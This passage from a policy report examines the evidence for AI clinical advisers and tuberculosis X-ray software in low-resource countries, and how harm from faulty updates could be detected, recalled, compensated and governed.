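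In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues compared models with local clinicians, also by grading answers to questions. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, which uses recordings of real consultations between community health workers and patients. Because the study is observational, it may show whether a model would have recommended a better referral, but not whether patients would have been healthier.

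### Tuberculosis software in Malawi

TB software can improve health more directly than a general adviser can, because it looks for one dangerous and curable disease. *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports the PROSPECT trial, which tested such software at a busy public clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. The researchers randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, an HIV test, or an HIV test plus a chest X-ray read by CAD4TB. Those whose X-rays scored 45 or more had a sputum test.

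| | Usual care | HIV test | HIV test and CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment within 56 days | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Median wait for treatment | 11 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Undiagnosed or untreated TB at day 56 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Deaths | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra cost per person | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |
| Extra cost per healthy year gained | – | $901 | $4,620 |

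People in the CAD group started TB treatment sooner and at a higher rate than those who received usual care. However, the numbers were very small, and the trial found no reduction in deaths or in TB still undiagnosed after eight weeks. The researchers had expected 17% of patients to start TB treatment, but far fewer needed it.

The comparison with usual care also attributes the effect of the HIV test to the software. It is fairer to compare with the group that had only the HIV test, and the higher rate of TB treatment relative to that group could be due to chance. The X-ray and software added about $16 per person and did not measurably improve quality of life.

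The last row of the table uses quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. The researchers' most generous threshold for good value was $1,200 per year gained, three times Malawi's annual income per person. The HIV test alone had an 84% chance of meeting that threshold, and the package with CAD had no chance. The long-established HIV test was therefore the cheapest and best-proven improvement in the trial, reducing undiagnosed or untreated HIV from 2.7% to 0.5%.

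However, eight weeks is too short to judge the value of finding TB, since most of the benefit is in the years a cured patient goes on to live. On the trial's figures, the software cost roughly $1,200 for each additional person who started treatment, compared with the HIV test alone. If each of them gained one healthy year as a result, the software would just about meet the threshold, and if they gained five, it would be very good value. If the clinic would have found these patients a few weeks later anyway, it would be poor value. The trial was too small and too short to show which of these is true.

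A better cut-off might have lowered the cost, which came mainly from sputum tests. More than two-thirds of the people X-rayed scored above 45, so the clinic still did 279 sputum tests to find 12 cases. The trial also used version 5 of CAD4TB, which is now well out of date.

### Whether the software is worth its price

Mateen and his co-authors relied partly on the Malawi results when they called TB software poor value for money. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) has had a better experience in a crowded district of Manila. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) reports that MSF screened more than 20,000 people there using CAD and confirmed TB in nearly 5% of them. More than 60% of those patients had reported no symptoms, so a nurse who asked only about coughs and fevers would have missed them.

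Min and colleagues put the price of a portable X-ray machine with software, accessories and an extended warranty at up to $100,000. They have also seen CAD systems go unused or be used wrongly because nobody had planned for training and support. The equipment cost per case found depends heavily on how much the machine is used and how common TB is among the people screened. If a $100,000 set screened 20,000 people and found 1,000 cases, the equipment would cost $100 per case. If it screened only 2,000 people, 1% of whom had TB, the equipment would cost at least $5,000 per case. Staff and sputum tests would add to both figures.

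So both sides may be right about the places they know. Nguyen and colleagues expect the software to be worth its cost mainly where many people have TB without symptoms and a programme screens large numbers. They also advise programmes to budget for maintenance, updates and training as well as the purchase price. A donor who pays only for the machine may leave the ministry with bills it can't pay.

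### Whether to wait for proof

One reading of this evidence is that ministries should wait for trials that show better health. The Nigerian study showed that clinicians' enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether a tool helps patients, and grades from doctors who never met the patient may be a poor guide too. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* warns against celebrating the 2025 Kenyan results too soon. Once every clinic has a tool, it is also much harder to find a comparison group or to admit that the money would have been better spent on staff.

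Others would accept evidence that a tool is reasonably safe and improves decisions. They can point out that ministries distribute treatment guidelines and textbooks without first proving in a trial that each one saves lives. The LLM in the Kenyan trial cost four cents per patient, excluding the record system and the coaching, which was less than the average saving of 15 cents on antibiotics. A trial large enough to settle the matter might finish after the model has gone out of use. GPT-4o was already an old model when Agweyu and colleagues published their results in the summer of 2026.

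Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The number needed depends heavily on which outcome the trial measures. The table uses the Kenyan trial's planning assumptions, except for the last row, whose starting figure is invented.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission or death within 14 days | 0.4% to 0.3% | About 180,000 |
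| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% to 1.5% | About 36,000 |
| Blood pressure under control after six months, among people with high blood pressure | 40% to 50% | About 1,300 |

Measuring treatment failure would take 36,000 patients, only about four times as many as the Kenyan trial, which makes it the obvious choice of outcome. But it depends partly on whether patients come back, and results from the 2025 study are a reason to distrust that as a measure of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some people are evidently satisfied with an antibiotic they don't need, so a tool that led clinicians to stop prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could improve care and also increase return visits.

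A more convincing trial could count hospital admissions and deaths over several months, track blood pressure in patients who have a problem with it, and have a doctor re-examine a random sample of patients, as in Kano. It would need several hundred clinicians from different kinds of clinic, including rural and public ones. A trial of TB software should follow people for at least a year, count deaths and undiagnosed cases, and offer HIV testing to both groups.

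Waiting can also harm patients. If AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, Penda would have 2,000 more failures a year without it. In most of these, the patient would return with the same complaint, but a few would be far worse. The trial's range is from 5,200 failures prevented a year to 400 caused. Delay probably does more harm in TB, which killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024. According to *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening*, about one in four people with TB goes undiagnosed or unreported.

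Adopting a tool that doesn't work would also take clinicians' time away from patients. In the 2025 study, visits with AI Consult took a median of 3.4 minutes longer. Across 400,000 visits, that would use up the working time of about 11 clinicians. In the later trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may shrink as clinicians get used to the tool.

The strength of evidence a ministry asks for should depend on what happens when the tool is wrong. The Kenyan results are good enough to justify cautious use of a cheap advisory tool by trained clinicians who still make the decisions. They don't justify telling the public that the tool makes patients healthier, and they provide little evidence about a chatbot that advises an untrained worker or a patient directly. Before a ministry adopts software that replaces a clinician or costs as much as several nurses, it should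 require evidence that the software benefits patients.

A ministry that has already decided to introduce an adviser of this kind can still test it during the rollout. Few programmes can reach every clinic at once, so the ministry could draw lots to decide which clinics get the tool first, then compare their patients with patients at clinics still waiting. Horizon1000, which aims to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, is large enough to do this. The comparison would have to begin before the first clinics received the tool, and its sponsors would have to agree to publish the results even if patients had not benefited.

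## Can harm be detected, and who answers for it?

A government that accepts an imperfect tool because its clinics have nothing better is taking a risk on its patients' behalf. That risk is easier to defend if someone would notice the tool doing more harm than expected, someone could stop its use, and the people it hurt could get compensation.

### From a missed diagnosis to a recall

Imagine a supplier updates the TB software in 50 clinics, each of which screens 1,000 people a year, 20 of them with TB. The new version gives slightly lower scores, so at the old cut-off it finds 15 of each clinic's 20 cases instead of 18. A woman with a cough scores 41, below the cut-off of 45, so the nurse sends her home. Two months later her relatives bring her to the district hospital, where a sputum test shows she has TB.

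The hospital doctor may not know that the software cleared the patient, and the nurse may never hear that she has TB. Even someone who knew both facts would learn little from one missed case, because the old version also missed two cases in 20. At each clinic, missed cases would rise from about two a year to about five, which could be bad luck, but across all 50 clinics they would rise from 100 to 250. The national TB programme is best placed to see that pattern, but only if hospitals ask new TB patients whether they had been screened.

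The programme could also look for the problem without waiting for people to fall ill. The cheapest check is to track the share of people the software flags each week. In the Vietnamese test of a software update, that share jumped from 58% to 79%, a change that a clinic tracking it would have noticed within days. A more reliable check is to test the sputum of some people the software has cleared. If the programme tested 80 of them in each clinic, or 4,000 in all, it would expect to find about 12 cases with the old version and about 24 with the new one. At $13 a test, this would cost $52,000, and the patients it found would get treatment.

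Somebody then has to find out which version of the software produced the woman's score. *Challenges to Reporting Medical Device-Associated Adverse Events* (Raju, Palatty and colleagues, 2026) reports on group discussions with 60 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and administrators at a teaching hospital in Kochi, India. Nurses said that staff often throw away a device's packaging, which has the batch number on it, before anyone tries to report a fault. With software, an update may erase the old version. Developers could solve this by printing the version number and cut-off on every result.

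The nurse may also prefer not to report the case. Staff in Kochi feared blame, especially when nobody could tell whether the device or its user was at fault, and they disliked the four-page paper form. The hospital's store kept a register of faulty goods to return to suppliers but did not send it to the national reporting programme. A nurse who complained to the software supplier might likewise get the problem fixed in her own clinic without the other 49 clinics hearing about it.

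Once the regulator hears of the problem, it can order the supplier's local agent to withdraw the update. The TB programme can act faster by lowering the cut-off until the correction arrives. The supplier may deny the problem, so the regulator needs its own access to the scores and test results. Raju and colleagues heard of manufacturers that denied a defect and replaced whole batches only after the hospital produced evidence.

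Withdrawing the update does not help the people already sent home. In six months the 50 clinics would have screened 25,000 people and missed about 125 cases, 75 more than with the old version. Software has an advantage over a drug here, because if the clinics have kept the X-rays, staff can run them through the corrected version and get a list of people to call back. They would also need phone numbers that still work.

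### How much harm anyone reports

Few poorer countries have a system that could trace a fault this far. *Medical device regulation and oversight in African countries*, a literature review, found that most countries had limited capacity to regulate devices after sale and inadequate means of recalling or withdrawing bad ones. *Strengthening regulation for medical products in Tanzania* reports that the country began monitoring device incidents after 2014, when it started regulating devices. Formal safety monitoring of medicines had started there in 1993.

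India set up a national system for reporting adverse events from medical devices in 2015. *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Indian Pharmacopoeia Commission collects reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients, reviews them with experts, and recommends action to the regulator. The yearly totals for device reports in the table below come from *DCGI*, a briefing by the training company KSG India. The other figures come from *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2026) and two studies of medicines in Africa, *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance* and *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa*.

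| Place | What people reported | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Device incidents and makers' safety notices | 406 in 2013, 874 in 2024 |
| India | Device incidents | 40 in 2015, 897 in 2019 |
| Malawi | Harm from medicines and vaccines | 22 from 2000 to 2016, then 511 in 30 months |
| All of Africa | Medication errors | 4,205 in 21 years, 0.4% of the world total |

Israel received roughly 100 times as many device reports per person as India, although Israel's total includes safety notices. The gap is surely too large to be explained by safer devices in India alone. Egypt, Morocco and South Africa sent 92% of Africa's reports of medication errors, and most other African countries sent none. A regulator that receives no reports of problems with its TB software therefore can't conclude that the software is free of problems.

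Reporting rose in Malawi after the government, the drug company GSK and PATH trained and mentored health workers, which suggests that reporting can grow quickly where somebody pays for it. Indian health workers also seem willing to report in principle. *Materiovigilance* describes a survey in central India in which 93% of health workers considered device reporting essential, but only 31% had ever seen the form.

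Nurses don't file most reports in wealthy countries either. According to Mishali and colleagues, manufacturers file 96.5% of the reports in the main American device database and health facilities about 0.5%. A small regulator might therefore get more from enforcing companies' duty to report than from sending forms to every clinic. But companies have an obvious reason to interpret that duty narrowly, and a developer can't report a missed case that no clinic has told it about.

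Prat reports that WHO is working towards a global database of field safety notices, the warnings that makers send to customers about a fault and what to do about it, so that one country's warnings can help others. WHO's software searches the web for these notices and sorts them, but many regulators post them as PDF files, which are hard to collect automatically. With a good database, an official in Lusaka could learn the same week that a German hospital had found a fault, but she would still need a list of the Zambian clinics using the faulty version.

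### Approving changes before the developer makes them

Since December 2022, American law has provided for the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which let developers make agreed changes without a new application. The developer must describe the changes and how it will test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

A developer of TB software might plan to retrain the model every year. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of cases and clear at least 70% of healthy people, using X-rays that the developer had not used for training. The developer could then release any version that passed. A change the plan did not cover, such as using the software on young children, might need a new review.

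Patients benefit because corrections reach them sooner. But a country that relies on the FDA's approval is also trusting versions that don't exist yet, and tests that may include none of its own patients. A new version could pass every test in the plan and still shift the scores, as the Vietnamese update did, and the country's own cut-off would then no longer suit the new version.

The relying country therefore needs the plan itself, with its pass marks, and notice of each release. It also needs the power to delay an update, so clinics' software must not update automatically. Finally, it needs a set of stored X-rays from its own patients. Under WHO's calibration toolkit, 276 stored X-rays are enough to choose a cut-off. An official could run the old and new versions on such a set before any clinic installed the update.

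A country that can't do this could approve only the version the foreign regulator examined and require an application for every change. Clinics would then wait longer for fixes to known faults, but officials would know which version the clinics were running.

### Who pays when the advice is wrong

The woman with TB, or her family, could seek compensation from the health worker, the health worker's employer, whether a clinic or the government, or whoever made or sold the software. Courts in many countries ask whether a health worker acted as a reasonable colleague with similar training would have. A clinical officer who followed bad advice has a fair defence if nobody with that training would have spotted the mistake.

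Clinicians may face a greater legal risk when they ignore good advice, because the software keeps a record of that advice. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, physicians reviewed some of the responses to red alerts and judged most of those unjustified. A patient's lawyer could use such records in court. Clinicians would then be safest obeying every alert, even a mistaken one. A badly designed liability rule could discourage the independent judgement that human oversight depends on.

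American law often protects manufacturers through the learned intermediary doctrine, which requires a maker of drugs or devices to warn the doctor rather than the patient, since the doctor can judge the risk. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that this reasoning fails for language models because a busy doctor is poorly placed to detect an invented but plausible justification. The European Union has moved towards holding developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the European market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission listed a separate proposal on AI liability for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme.

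India and South Africa both have consumer laws that can make a company pay for a defective product, but the laws differ in ways that would matter to our patient.

| | South Africa: Consumer Protection Act 2008 | India: Consumer Protection Act 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Yes, the definition of goods includes it | Unclear, since the definition describes solids, liquids and gases |
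| If the maker is abroad | The importer is liable even without negligence | The seller can be liable if Indian courts can't reach the maker |
| Main difficulty | Proving that the software was defective | Consumer courts generally exclude treatment that a public clinic gives everyone free |

South Africa's rule is better for her on paper, but she would still have to show a defect, and a missed case is not necessarily a defect. If the developer accurately disclosed that its software missed 10% of cases, she might be among that 10%. The bad update gives her a much stronger claim, provided somebody recorded which version of the software was in use.

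#### Why rich countries' rules don't travel well

The American doctrine assumes a doctor who can judge the maker's warning. A community health worker with a few weeks' training cannot fill that role, and where TB software replaces the human reader, there may be nobody to fill it. Rich countries' rules also depend on insurers, affordable lawyers and courts that decide cases while the patient is alive. If a ministry copied the rules without these, patients would gain a right that few could use.

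Developers may test risky models where liability is weak. Suppose a new model seriously injures one patient in 10,000, and a developer tries it on 100,000 people. It can expect to injure 10 of them. If each injury costs the developer $500,000 in one country and an average of $5,000 in another, where few victims sue, it can expect to pay $5 million in the first and $50,000 in the second. Xu warns that differences between national rules encourage this kind of regulatory arbitrage in poorer countries. But if a small country adopted the highest penalties anywhere, developers might not sell there.

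Xu proposes that developers carry more of the liability as their systems become more independent of human review, judging independence by how people use the system. In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, clinicians have accepted 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" ratings for a year, so Xu would reconsider whether it still counts as a tool under human review. Under this proposal, the developer of TB software that replaces the human reader would carry much of the liability, and the nurse much less. That seems fair because the nurse can't check the reading, but nobody has tested the proposal in practice.

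A compensation fund would spare patients a lawsuit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme COVAX set one up that let people in 92 poorer economies claim for serious vaccine injuries without proving fault. Missed diagnoses are far more common than such injuries. A levy of 10 cents per X-ray would raise $100,000 for every million people screened. If 2% of them had TB and the software missed a tenth of those, the fund would have $50 for each missed patient. If the fund paid only for harm caused by faults, it could pay about $1,300 to each of the 75 extra people missed after the bad update.

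### Ethics review and what patients learn

Companies sometimes test health AI on patients without outside review. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) explains that a company may describe such work as product improvement, so it may never reach a research ethics committee. Committees also tend to examine studies before they start, while many of AI's risks appear later. They are supposed to keep checking studies after they begin, but often lack the money to do so.

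WHO published the report in July, and WHO (2026) announced it on 21 September as a set of recommendations. The report itself calls them "considerations" and a starting point. The main ones are:

- Ethics committees should have more money and training, and members who understand AI. They should also include a representative of patients or of others whom the research affects.
- A country with little AI research could create one specialised national committee, or share a regional one with its neighbours.
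- Researchers should give the committee a risk assessment, details of the training data and the results of tests for bias.
- Governments should check that companies' own ethics committees judge independently.
- Funders should require partners to share risks and benefits fairly, and should pay for researchers in poorer countries to develop and use AI.
- Regulators should check that developers have dealt with the risks an ethics committee identified.

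WHO also asks researchers, committees and journals to watch for "ethics dumping", in which researchers do in one country what another would forbid. The advice is sensible, but it isn't binding and it adds work for committees that are already short of staff. A shared regional committee is probably the most practical suggestion for small countries, partly because it would make it harder for a company to seek out the most lenient committee.

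According to WHO, researchers should tell participants that AI plays a central part in the study, what its risks are, who will receive their data, and that some models can't erase data once they have it. Researchers may also need to tell them the expected error rate. They don't necessarily have to explain how the algorithm reaches each answer, just as doctors can't always explain exactly how a medicine works.

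These rules concern research. When a ministry adopts the same tool for routine care, patients usually don't sign anything, and they may not learn that software analysed their X-ray. Kenya's Data Protection Act requires organisations to notify people of significant decisions made solely by automated means, and lets people ask for a decision that isn't fully automated. A clinic that bought the software because it had no radiologist would have to send the X-ray elsewhere to honour such a request.

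The clinic could at least tell every patient it sends home: "A computer read your X-ray. It misses about one in ten people with TB, so come back in two weeks if you are still coughing." This takes a few seconds and treats the patient as someone entitled to know. It also helps the clinic detect harm, because the woman in the example would have had a reason to return before she needed a hospital.

### Who sits on the committees

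Most of the people who write the standards live outside low-resource countries. No African or South Asian regulator sits on the management committee of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. India and Ghana are affiliates, so they can attend open sessions but don't take part in the committee's decisions.

Formal voting power is more equal at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards many device makers follow. Each national standards body that registers as a participating member of a committee has one vote. But employers or national bodies usually pay for the time and travel of the experts who draft the text, and large manufacturers can afford this more easily than a standards office in Lilongwe.

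WHO's expert group on the ethics and governance of health AI has 21 members. According to the affiliations WHO lists, 14 work in high-income countries and the other seven work in India, South Africa, China, Jordan and Malaysia. None works in a low-income country or for a patients' organisation. Of the 27 outside reviewers of the ethics report, 22 worked in Japan or New Zealand and one worked in Africa.

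WHO also runs the Global Initiative on AI for Health with two other UN agencies. WHO's *Third meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health* (2026) announced a meeting in Hangzhou, China, that September. Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues write in *Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)* that poorer countries' lack of representation makes their problems harder to understand. All 18 authors gave addresses in the United States, Britain, Switzerland or Saudi Arabia.

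Giving poorer countries more seats on standards committees would not be enough. WHO observes that researchers in these countries may accept methods they consider unethical because they need a richer partner's funding. A committee member whose ministry depends on a donor could face the same pressure.

#### What people in these countries say

*Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews with 21 health AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries. They considered human oversight indispensable, but said that local developers and regulators often lacked training in AI ethics and relied too much on foreign experts. One complained that a model with 99% accuracy was of little practical use. All 21 came from projects with Canadian government funding, so their views may not be typical even of developers.

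Health workers' views are more mixed. Nurses in Benin set aside imported apps, while health workers in Kano welcomed an LLM's advice. Much less is known about what patients would accept, and general questions about trust in AI would not reveal it. A useful study would describe a real choice, for example by asking people near a clinic whether they would rather use software today that misses two cases in 20 or travel 40 kilometres to a radiologist who misses one.

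### Whether the people at risk should decide

Experts can't settle how to weigh the cases the software misses against the cost of the journey. An engineer can measure the missed cases and an economist can estimate the cost, but neither knows how a mother with three children and no savings would weigh them. She will also live with the consequences, which is a good reason to give people like her a say in the standard.

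Defenders of expertise can reply that patients can't see the most dangerous faults. For example, patients wouldn't know if a developer had tested its software on the same images used to train it. People can also want a bad product because of hype or desperation, and a community meeting may reflect the views of its most powerful members. If residents voted to accept software whose accuracy figures were false, their consent would be worth very little.

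This objection shows that patients need experts, but not that experts should choose for them. Experts should establish how the software performs and reject dishonest evidence. Patients and health workers should then help decide how many missed cases are tolerable, what the clinic should tell people, and when the programme should stop. They will disagree among themselves, so someone accountable still has to make the final decision and publish the reasons.

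### How a country could show that it is ready

A statute is weak evidence that a country can detect and stop harm. Israel's 2012 Medical Devices Act has still not come into force, yet Mishali and colleagues found a working reporting system there, which operates mainly through conditions on companies' product registrations. New Zealand has no specific law on AI or on software as a medical device. According to WHO, its public health service has a laboratory that can test AI tools on the country's own data, and a national group with clinical, legal, Māori and consumer perspectives that reviews proposals to introduce them.

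The regulator would learn more from a drill. It could pick one version of the TB software without warning, pretend it was faulty, and count how many of the 50 clinics confirmed within a week that they could stop using it. It could then ask ten of them for the names and phone numbers of everyone that version had cleared in the past month. The ministry should also be able to show which version each clinic uses, what it found when it last tested people the software had cleared, and who would pay if a fault injured someone.

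Some rich countries might fail such a drill too, so failing it should not bar a country from using AI. The result could instead determine how widely the country uses a tool. A ministry that can trace patients from 20 clinics but not from 500 could start with the 20 and add more as its records improve.
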